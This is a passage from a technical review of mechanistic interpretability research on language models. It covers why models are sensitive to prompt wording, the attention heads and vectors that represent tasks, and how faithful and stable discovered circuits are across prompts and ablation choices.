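Two prompts with the same meaning should therefore get similar answers if their states are close or the output responds weakly to changes in the state. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the states grew from almost 0 to about 70. The product of the gradient and the distance rose with depth in all 11 models. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its stages. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

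The distances for the image classifier and the language models can't be compared directly, because only the classifier's vectors were scaled to length 1. Vectors of that length can be at most 2 apart, so the distance of 70 shows that the language models' vectors weren't scaled. The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth because each layer adds to it, so the distance between two states can grow even if the angle between them stays the same.

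A high upper bound also doesn't mean that the output changes much. The estimate itself is

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the change in state. The bound assumes that $\cos\theta$ is 1 or −1. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the true change could easily be fifty times smaller than the bound. One of Liu and Chu's own checks shows that the two can come apart. When they used a digit as the token $y$ instead of one of the answer letters, the bound went up, but the actual difference in log probability went down.

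They also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity. For each question, this is the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If 6 of 12 templates lead to a right answer, 36 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the score is 0.55. A model that is always right or always wrong scores 0. Within each family of models, a higher bound went with a higher score, but each family had only two or three models.

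### Which edits move the state most

Liu and Chu used the distance $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$ to compare kinds of edits. In most of their 11 models and five datasets, typing errors moved the state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. They attribute this to the tokeniser, since a typing error can split a word into unfamiliar pieces. Reordering many tokens in a template always moved the state further than reordering a few.

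The paper contradicts itself on whether such reordering has a larger effect than replacing a word with a synonym. The main text says that reordering does, while the appendix says that synonyms do in every case. The synonym's position also mattered, but not consistently across models. In the Pythia models, synonyms in the second half of the template moved the state further at every size. The same was true of the two smaller Qwen1.5 models, but at 4 billion parameters synonyms in the first half moved it further. All these results describe distances between states rather than changes in answers, so they show only which edits could affect the answers more.

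In another analysis, the template explained more of the variation in the right answer's logit than the question did, except in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The way the templates end may partly explain this result, which Liu and Chu find counterintuitive. Some templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a natural next token. Others stop after the last option, where a letter is much less natural, especially for models without instruction tuning, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. A template that raises the logits of all four letters by the same amount would also add to this variation without changing which letter the model prefers.

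### Where the first-order account stops

Liu and Chu tested the role of distance directly by replacing the state from one prompt with the state from the other, which makes $\Delta h$ zero at that layer. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge questions, the log probability of the right answer differed between prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced this difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All the other models showed the same trend.

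This method, activation patching, shows that the difference between the prompts passes through the replaced states. It is weaker evidence for the Taylor account, because the numbers would fall with depth under almost any explanation of prompt sensitivity. Replacing the final state would remove the difference completely in any model, because only that state determines the next token. After a later replacement, the remaining layers can add less from the rest of the original prompt.

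Like attribution patching, the expansion is only guaranteed to be accurate for small differences between states, but the account is meant to explain differences that grow large. Because the expansion omits higher-order terms, the real change can also exceed the upper bound. Liu and Chu name second-order terms as a next step. Even with those terms, the account would give the size of a change but wouldn't identify the components that cause it or explain why one wording works better than another.

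### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, look for such components. They compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that show examples, using 17 simple tasks that included capitals, antonyms and the next item in a sequence. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same antonym questions was four times as high with the best prompt as with the worst. Some of that difference could come from marking, since many words have more than one acceptable opposite.

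They converted each attention head's output into logits with the logit lens and found heads whose top tokens describe the task:

| Prompt | Head | Top tokens include |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | 16.25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | 16.25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | 16.25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | 13.22 | opposite, reverse |
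| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | 13.22 | multiple |

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For each task, they listed words that describe it, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head qualifies if its top ten tokens include a listed word in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, which is a low threshold.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. This overlap matters because a head could pass the test on instructions just by copying words from the prompt. For example, "The capital city of Japan is" already contains "city". A list of countries and capitals doesn't contain the word, so a head that produces "cities" there must have got it from the relation between each country and its capital.

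To check whether the heads carry the same signal in both styles, Yang and colleagues averaged their outputs over many prompts, multiplied the averages by a constant and inserted them while the model processed prompts that contained only the query, such as "Japan:", which it had originally got wrong. Averages from examples and from five different instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not, although the two tasks share some heads. Depending on the task, the procedure recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, so for some tasks most of the necessary information must be elsewhere.

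### What goes wrong in a failing prompt

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and the heads' outputs were larger. Adding examples had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with either the number of active heads or the size of their outputs. These are correlations, and query difficulty could explain them. For example, a model may both respond more strongly to a well-known country and be more likely to know its capital.

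Yang and colleagues therefore took prompts that had failed and replaced the task heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers and made later heads, which retrieve facts about the query, more likely to promote the right answer. The task heads seem to select which fact the later heads retrieve, without supplying it themselves.

The repairs show that a stronger signal can correct some failures, but not that a weak signal caused them, because an unusually strong push towards "city" might also overcome some other problem. The prompts had all failed beforehand, so accuracy could only go up. Too much amplification also causes errors. In a programming test, moderately amplifying heads that produce "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python in 90% of cases, but amplifying them more strongly made it write "Python" repeatedly.

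Some failures come from a prompt that suggests a second task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should name the Bluesmobile's producer, "Dodge". But North Korea is both the Hwasong-6 missile's producer and its country, and the model answered "America". Even a lenient marker would reject that answer, so strict marking can't explain errors of this kind. Prompts with such ambiguous examples activated the heads for the intended task less and the heads for the competing task more. Something similar happens with ambiguous past-tense examples like "put, put".

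The results come from models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the tasks have obvious names. An attention head could carry a rule without an obvious name, such as "add 3, then subtract 1", in a form that the logit lens can't turn into words.

### Function vectors that depend on the format

Yang and colleagues' prompts differ in how they present the task, but the answer is always a word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, also changed the form of the answer. They tested seven relations, such as antonym and cause to effect, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and English multiple-choice questions with answers like "(d)".

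Researchers built function vectors from the attention heads with the largest causal effects, measured by patching across all three formats. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a cosine similarity close to zero. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. The vectors grouped by type of question much more than by relation, even when the model answered multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter.

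To look for a representation that doesn't depend on format, Opiełka and colleagues selected heads in a different way:

1. For each head, compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts.
2. Give each pair a 1 if the two prompts show the same relation and a 0 otherwise, ignoring the format.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these two sets of numbers.
4. Add up the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations.

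The result is a concept vector. These vectors grouped mainly by relation, although the format still had some effect. The heads were mostly different from the function-vector heads, and the top five of each kind had none in common in any of the four models. The separation is less clear further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, 28 heads were in both top 100s, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

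The two kinds of vector also had different effects. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models three examples of a relation followed by two translations into French, so that the models would normally translate the next word. They then added a vector for the first relation. For Llama-3.1-70B, with antonym as the relation and "salty" as the query, the table shows the tokens that gained most, in percentage points.

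| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The French function vector promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and the multiple-choice one promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" every time. Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength of the vectors and the number of heads using antonym prompts, so the vectors may work less well for other relations. Across relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched.

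Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, but not to introduce one. Patching single heads didn't identify the concept-vector heads, even when the patched state came from a prompt in one format and went into a prompt in another. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the relation for other heads to use, or might belong to a backup circuit with little influence on ordinary prompts.

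### Concepts that work and concepts that don't

In an earlier study from the same group, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found stable concept vectors for antonyms and categories in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, but not for "previous" and "next". Some prompts asked for the next item in a known list, such as Tuesday after Monday. Others showed a row of letters, dots and a star, and the answer was the letter after the star. The vectors for "previous" and "next" grouped by known list or by surface format instead of by concept.

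The lack of a shared vector here is unsurprising. Getting from Monday to Tuesday requires an order learned in training, but the letter after the star can be found from positions in the prompt alone. People use the word "next" for both tasks, but a successor head would help only with the first. The result fits the evidence that sequence continuation in these models depends on particular learned lists.

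The earlier study, by Opiełka and colleagues, also found that a concept vector could identify the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the task signal is weaker in failing prompts, because a signal can point in the right direction and still be too weak to determine the answer. Opiełka and colleagues compared only the directions of the vectors, while Yang and colleagues measured the size of the heads' outputs.

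### One representation of the task or several?

Yang and colleagues emphasise a representation that different prompts share, while Opiełka and colleagues emphasise that the heads with the most causal effect depend on the format. Their measurements mostly don't conflict, because the two studies changed different things. Switching from examples to an instruction keeps the form of the answer the same, but switching to multiple choice requires the model to compare options and produce a letter. In their earlier study, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation grouped together when only the language changed.

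Near-zero similarity between function vectors also doesn't rule out a shared part. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $c$ for the relation and a part $f$ for the format, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. If $f$ is three times as long as $c$, then

$$\text{same relation, different format: } \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert f\rVert^2} = 0.1 \qquad \text{same format, different relation: } \frac{\lVert f\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert f\rVert^2} = 0.9$$

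These values are close to the measured ones, although every vector contains the relation in the same form. A large format component could hide a shared concept, even though Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity would reveal it.

The patching results offer some support for a shared part. In Llama-3.1-70B, inserting one attention head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, so the model could use something from the multiple-choice state in the other format. In the opposite direction, the largest gain was only 0.02, perhaps because the model needs more than the relation to pick the right letter. The results also don't rule out the possibility that the later layers can use several unrelated codes for the same relation.

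Studies disagree about how strongly a shared representation affects a model's answers. Concept vectors had almost no effect without examples, whereas lexical task heads could make a model do a task from the query alone. The methods differ enough to explain this. Opiełka and colleagues picked heads that had to distinguish all seven relations and added the outputs of at most five of them at a single layer. Yang and colleagues picked heads separately for each task and replaced their outputs wherever they occurred. Neither study compared the two kinds of head. Amplifying the lexical task heads on multiple-choice prompts would be a more direct test. If the heads' average outputs from open-ended prompts helped the model choose the right letter, the shared signal would work in a format to which function vectors hardly transfer.

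The evidence so far suggests that a model uses some of the same information about a task across formats, but that many of the mechanisms for producing an answer depend on the format. Yang and colleagues accept that instructions and examples also use different mechanisms, and cite work by Davidson and colleagues (2025) in which function vectors from instructions came mostly from different attention heads than those from examples. The question is open for models of up to 3 billion parameters, because neither group tested any.

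## Whether a circuit found on one prompt holds on another

Researchers usually find a circuit on one kind of prompt and then describe it as the model's way of doing the task. Lan and colleagues found theirs on sentences like "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3.", which leaves open whether GPT-2 Small uses the same components to continue "1, 2, 3," or a column of numbers. To find out, a researcher has to run the circuit on those other prompts and compare its results with the full model's.

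### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, a researcher replaces the output of everything outside it, usually with states from corrupted prompts, and records the score. Faithfulness is how closely this score matches the full model's. The simplest measure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. A second version subtracts the score on the corrupted prompt first:

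$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{model}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the model scores 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 3, the simple ratio is 0.75 and the second version gives 0.8. The ideal is 1, and values above 1 are also a mismatch because the circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M.

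The second version is unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because it divides by a number near zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a prompt on which a GPT-2 Small circuit with 31 connections missed the ideal value by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They attribute such extremes mostly to the small denominator, so a bad score on one prompt is weak evidence that the circuit is bad.

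A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. To test this, a researcher removes the same set of components $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and checks that the two scores $F$ stay close:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

Lan and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of the effect of removing head 9.1. If the full model scores 100 on numerals, the numeral circuit scores 81. Removing the head lowers the model's score by 8.8%, to about 91, and the circuit's by 34.9%, to about 53. The gap between them grows from 19 to about 38, so the circuit is incomplete.

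In principle the gap should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. A circuit with 14 heads has 16,384 subsets, so researchers test only some of them. They often remove the whole circuit and check that the model fails. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for 75 circuits that copy a repeated pattern, in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six.

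Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. A crude measure is its size: the numeral circuit has 14 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, or 9.7%. A stricter test requires that each component $v$ make a difference to the circuit, if necessary after the removal of some other set $K$:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

If heads A and B can each produce the answer alone, A looks unnecessary while B is present. Once B is removed, removing A as well lowers the score from, say, 4 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

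### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components change their output after a researcher removes an earlier one, partly compensating for its removal. Bayat Makou and colleagues trace the idea to McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that backup heads contributed more after important attention heads were removed, and called this the Hydra effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* had reported similar backups in the circuit for the John and Mary sentence.

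Ablation can understate what a component normally does, because later components may compensate for its removal. Suppose a head directly contributes 2.0 of a 4.0 logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference only to 3.5. Later components have made up 1.5 of the 2.0, and a researcher who looked only at the ablation would credit the head with 0.5.

Such a gap can also appear without a backup, because some later components normally cancel part of what a head writes. Once the head is removed, they have less to cancel, so the score falls by less than 2.0. A better test is to remove the suspected backup together with the head. If it is a backup, the score should fall by much more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

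### A circuit that outperforms its model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small works on changed prompts. In the usual account, this circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", this leaves Mary.

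Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" into the prompt, so that both names occur twice. In another version they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times. The three-step procedure should fail on both versions. The table gives logit differences, with faithfulness as the simple ratio in brackets. The last column is for new circuits they found on the changed prompts.

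| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

On the changed prompts, the original circuit still prefers the right name, and more strongly than the full model does. Nainani and colleagues found that this was an artefact of the test. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repeated names. The test replaces all other paths with averages, so those heads receive no information about the repeated "Mary", and the circuit always suppresses John, which happens to be correct. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to John as to Mary in the isolated circuit.

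Comparing the circuit's score with the model's shows that the circuit does not transfer perfectly, although it would appear to if we counted only right answers.

The new circuits use the same 26 heads as the original. They add 10 connections to the original 110 when Mary's name appears twice, and 20 when it appears three times, all to carry information from the extra mentions. Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, since the researchers searched the whole model again and found no important new ones. But the connections changed, even though the new prompts differ from the old by only a sentence or two. The model also did better when Mary's name came first, probably because head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name appears first.

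### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation. They argue that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

With the number prompt, for example, a circuit could pass a test that replaces activations with their averages over shuffled numbers but fail one that replaces them with zeros, because only the averages preserve the information that a number comes next.

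The effect can be large, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. When the rest of the model received states from corrupted prompts, every circuit in the models above 70 million parameters recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zero ablation, the circuits in the larger models did little better than chance.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test keeps only the selected connections or every connection that leaves a selected component. Keeping every connection lets information flow along routes that the search had rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of these circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so two studies can report very different scores for the same list of heads.

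### How much circuits vary between samples

If a circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts of the same kind, a difference between the circuits for two formats may come from the choice of prompts and not the format. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 56 have an index of 56 / 144, or 0.39.

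In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit on each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches 0.8 on this test.

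Part of the cause is that the same connection matters more on some prompts than on others. When the effects were measured exactly in GPT-2 Small, their standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

The settings of the search can matter even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits for the greater-than task with an overlap of only 0.086. One circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, so they must have shared three of the 35 connections that appeared in either. This measure exaggerates the difference a little, because the overlap would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Despite the small overlap, the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

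Wu and colleagues reduced how much circuits vary between samples by better estimating each connection's importance. An earlier method multiplies the average gradient between the corrupted and clean inputs by the total change in the connection's state. Their method divides the path between the inputs into steps and multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, circuits from different samples often overlapped more than with the earlier method, and otherwise overlapped about as much.

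The paper also proves that its score ranks connections in the order of their true patching effects in the simplified case where the output is a sum of separate branches. This doesn't guarantee that a new sample will give the same circuit.

### Different templates, different circuits?

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 Small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and in the John and Mary task and the greater-than task. Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because a task can have endless templates.

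Méloux and colleagues found a much higher average overlap, 0.799, when they paraphrased the prompts. But they didn't paraphrase prompts for verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap. They also averaged importance over whole datasets, which hides differences between individual prompts.

A low overlap between circuits doesn't by itself mean that the model computes the answer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the copying task fixed, varied only how common the words were, and searched for a circuit three times in each condition. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same condition overlapped by 0.385 on average and circuits from different conditions by 0.366, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

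When connections found in only one condition were added to the core shared by all conditions, they improved accuracy in the other conditions, on average, by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. A larger core, shared by most conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore differed mostly in connections that were interchangeable.

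To check their method, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect the difference. The transfer tests are good evidence about word frequency, but they can't settle the dispute about templates because every prompt had the same layout.

Wu and colleagues' evidence about templates mostly concerns how much circuits overlap. They rank connections by gradients, and Zhang and Wang warn that errors in gradient-based estimates can lead to the wrong circuit. Wu and colleagues do describe one failure of transfer, in which patching a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones, but one case doesn't show how common such failures are.

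Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues (2026) also found that circuits for the John and Mary task cluster by prompt template, using a method without patching. This was true in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The head that copies the name kept its role across templates, but the signals inside it could be entirely different, which a list of heads would not show.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) disputes the idea that varying circuits are different forms of one mechanism. It varied choices such as the ablation, the score and the wording for one task in GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size (an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42), but their functions were almost uncorrelated. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, used one procedure for their main comparison. This difference may matter because, as Miller and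 colleagues argue, changing the ablation changes the task that the circuit has to do, so functionally different circuits are to be expected.

### Several circuits for one sequence task

Lan and colleagues report that several slightly different circuits perform similarly on the same sequence task. The important heads appear in most of these circuits, regardless of the method, score or dataset. Lan and colleagues therefore advise readers to pay less attention to the minor heads and exact scores. They don't report how many such circuits there are or how much they overlap.

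Their main results allow a rough estimate, since the numeral and month circuits both work on months. The two circuits share 8 of their 19 heads, an overlap of 0.42. The shared heads include 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1, which supports the claim that the important heads recur.

Backup heads would produce this pattern. If a late head and an early head can each do the same job, a search that starts from the last layer removes the late head first, because the early head can still do the job. The search then has to keep the early head. A search that starts from the first layer removes the early head and keeps the late one, and the two circuits score the same.

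In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues had to remove about 40 to 80 attention heads before the model failed on most prompts like "1 2 3". They suggest that the model's large circuits may contain many backup circuits, though general damage to the model could also explain the failures.

Their GPT-2 Small prompts also vary little, since they come from three templates ("born in", "lost in" and "done in") and always have the same spacing between sequence members. Lan and colleagues note that head 7.11 may track where in this repeating pattern the next member should appear. If so, its role could change with different spacing.

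### A test with commas, new lines and sentences

A reader with a small model and some programming experience could test the number circuit directly:

1. Write the same sequences in four formats: with spaces ("1 2 3"), with commas ("1, 2, 3,"), on separate lines, and in sentences. Use many starting numbers, keep to numbers that are single tokens, and set half the sequences aside for testing.
2. Choose the right token to score in each format. In GPT-2, the answer is " 4" with a leading space after a comma, but "4" without one after a line break.
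3. Measure the full model on clean and corrupted prompts in each format. Leave out any format in which the model fails or the two scores are close.
4. Find a circuit on the version with spaces. Repeat the search on resampled prompts to see how much the circuit varies within one format.
5. Run this circuit on the other formats and compute its faithfulness. Take the replacement states from corrupted prompts in the format under test, since states from a bare list could disrupt a sentence for reasons unrelated to counting.
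6. Find a circuit for each of the other formats too, and test every circuit on every format. Include random circuits of the same size, and repeat the tests with a second kind of ablation.

There is reason to expect the bare list's circuit to fail on at least one other prompt. Only the bare list ends with the latest number, so its circuit may lack the heads that carry the number to a final comma, line break or word. Heads 7.11 and 8.11 are the most likely to be missing, since L and colleagues found the main difference between bare lists and sentences there.

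The overlap between formats means little without the overlap between repeated searches in one format, and neither means much without the faithfulness scores:

| Overlap between formats | Faithfulness on the new format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| as high as between repeats | close to 1 | the same circuit |
| lower than between repeats | close to 1 | interchangeable routes |
| lower than between repeats | well below 1 | missing or different components |
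| any | well above 1 | the circuit leaves out something that works against the answer, or the ablation does part of the task |

If the circuit fails on sentences, the reader can add heads 7.11 and 8.11, or their missing connections, and run it again. If faithfulness recovers, that would mean the sentence format needs extra steps around the same core, as prompts with extra mentions of Mary did. If faithfulness stays low even after the reader restores every route to the last position, the model probably uses a different method to continue sequences in sentences.
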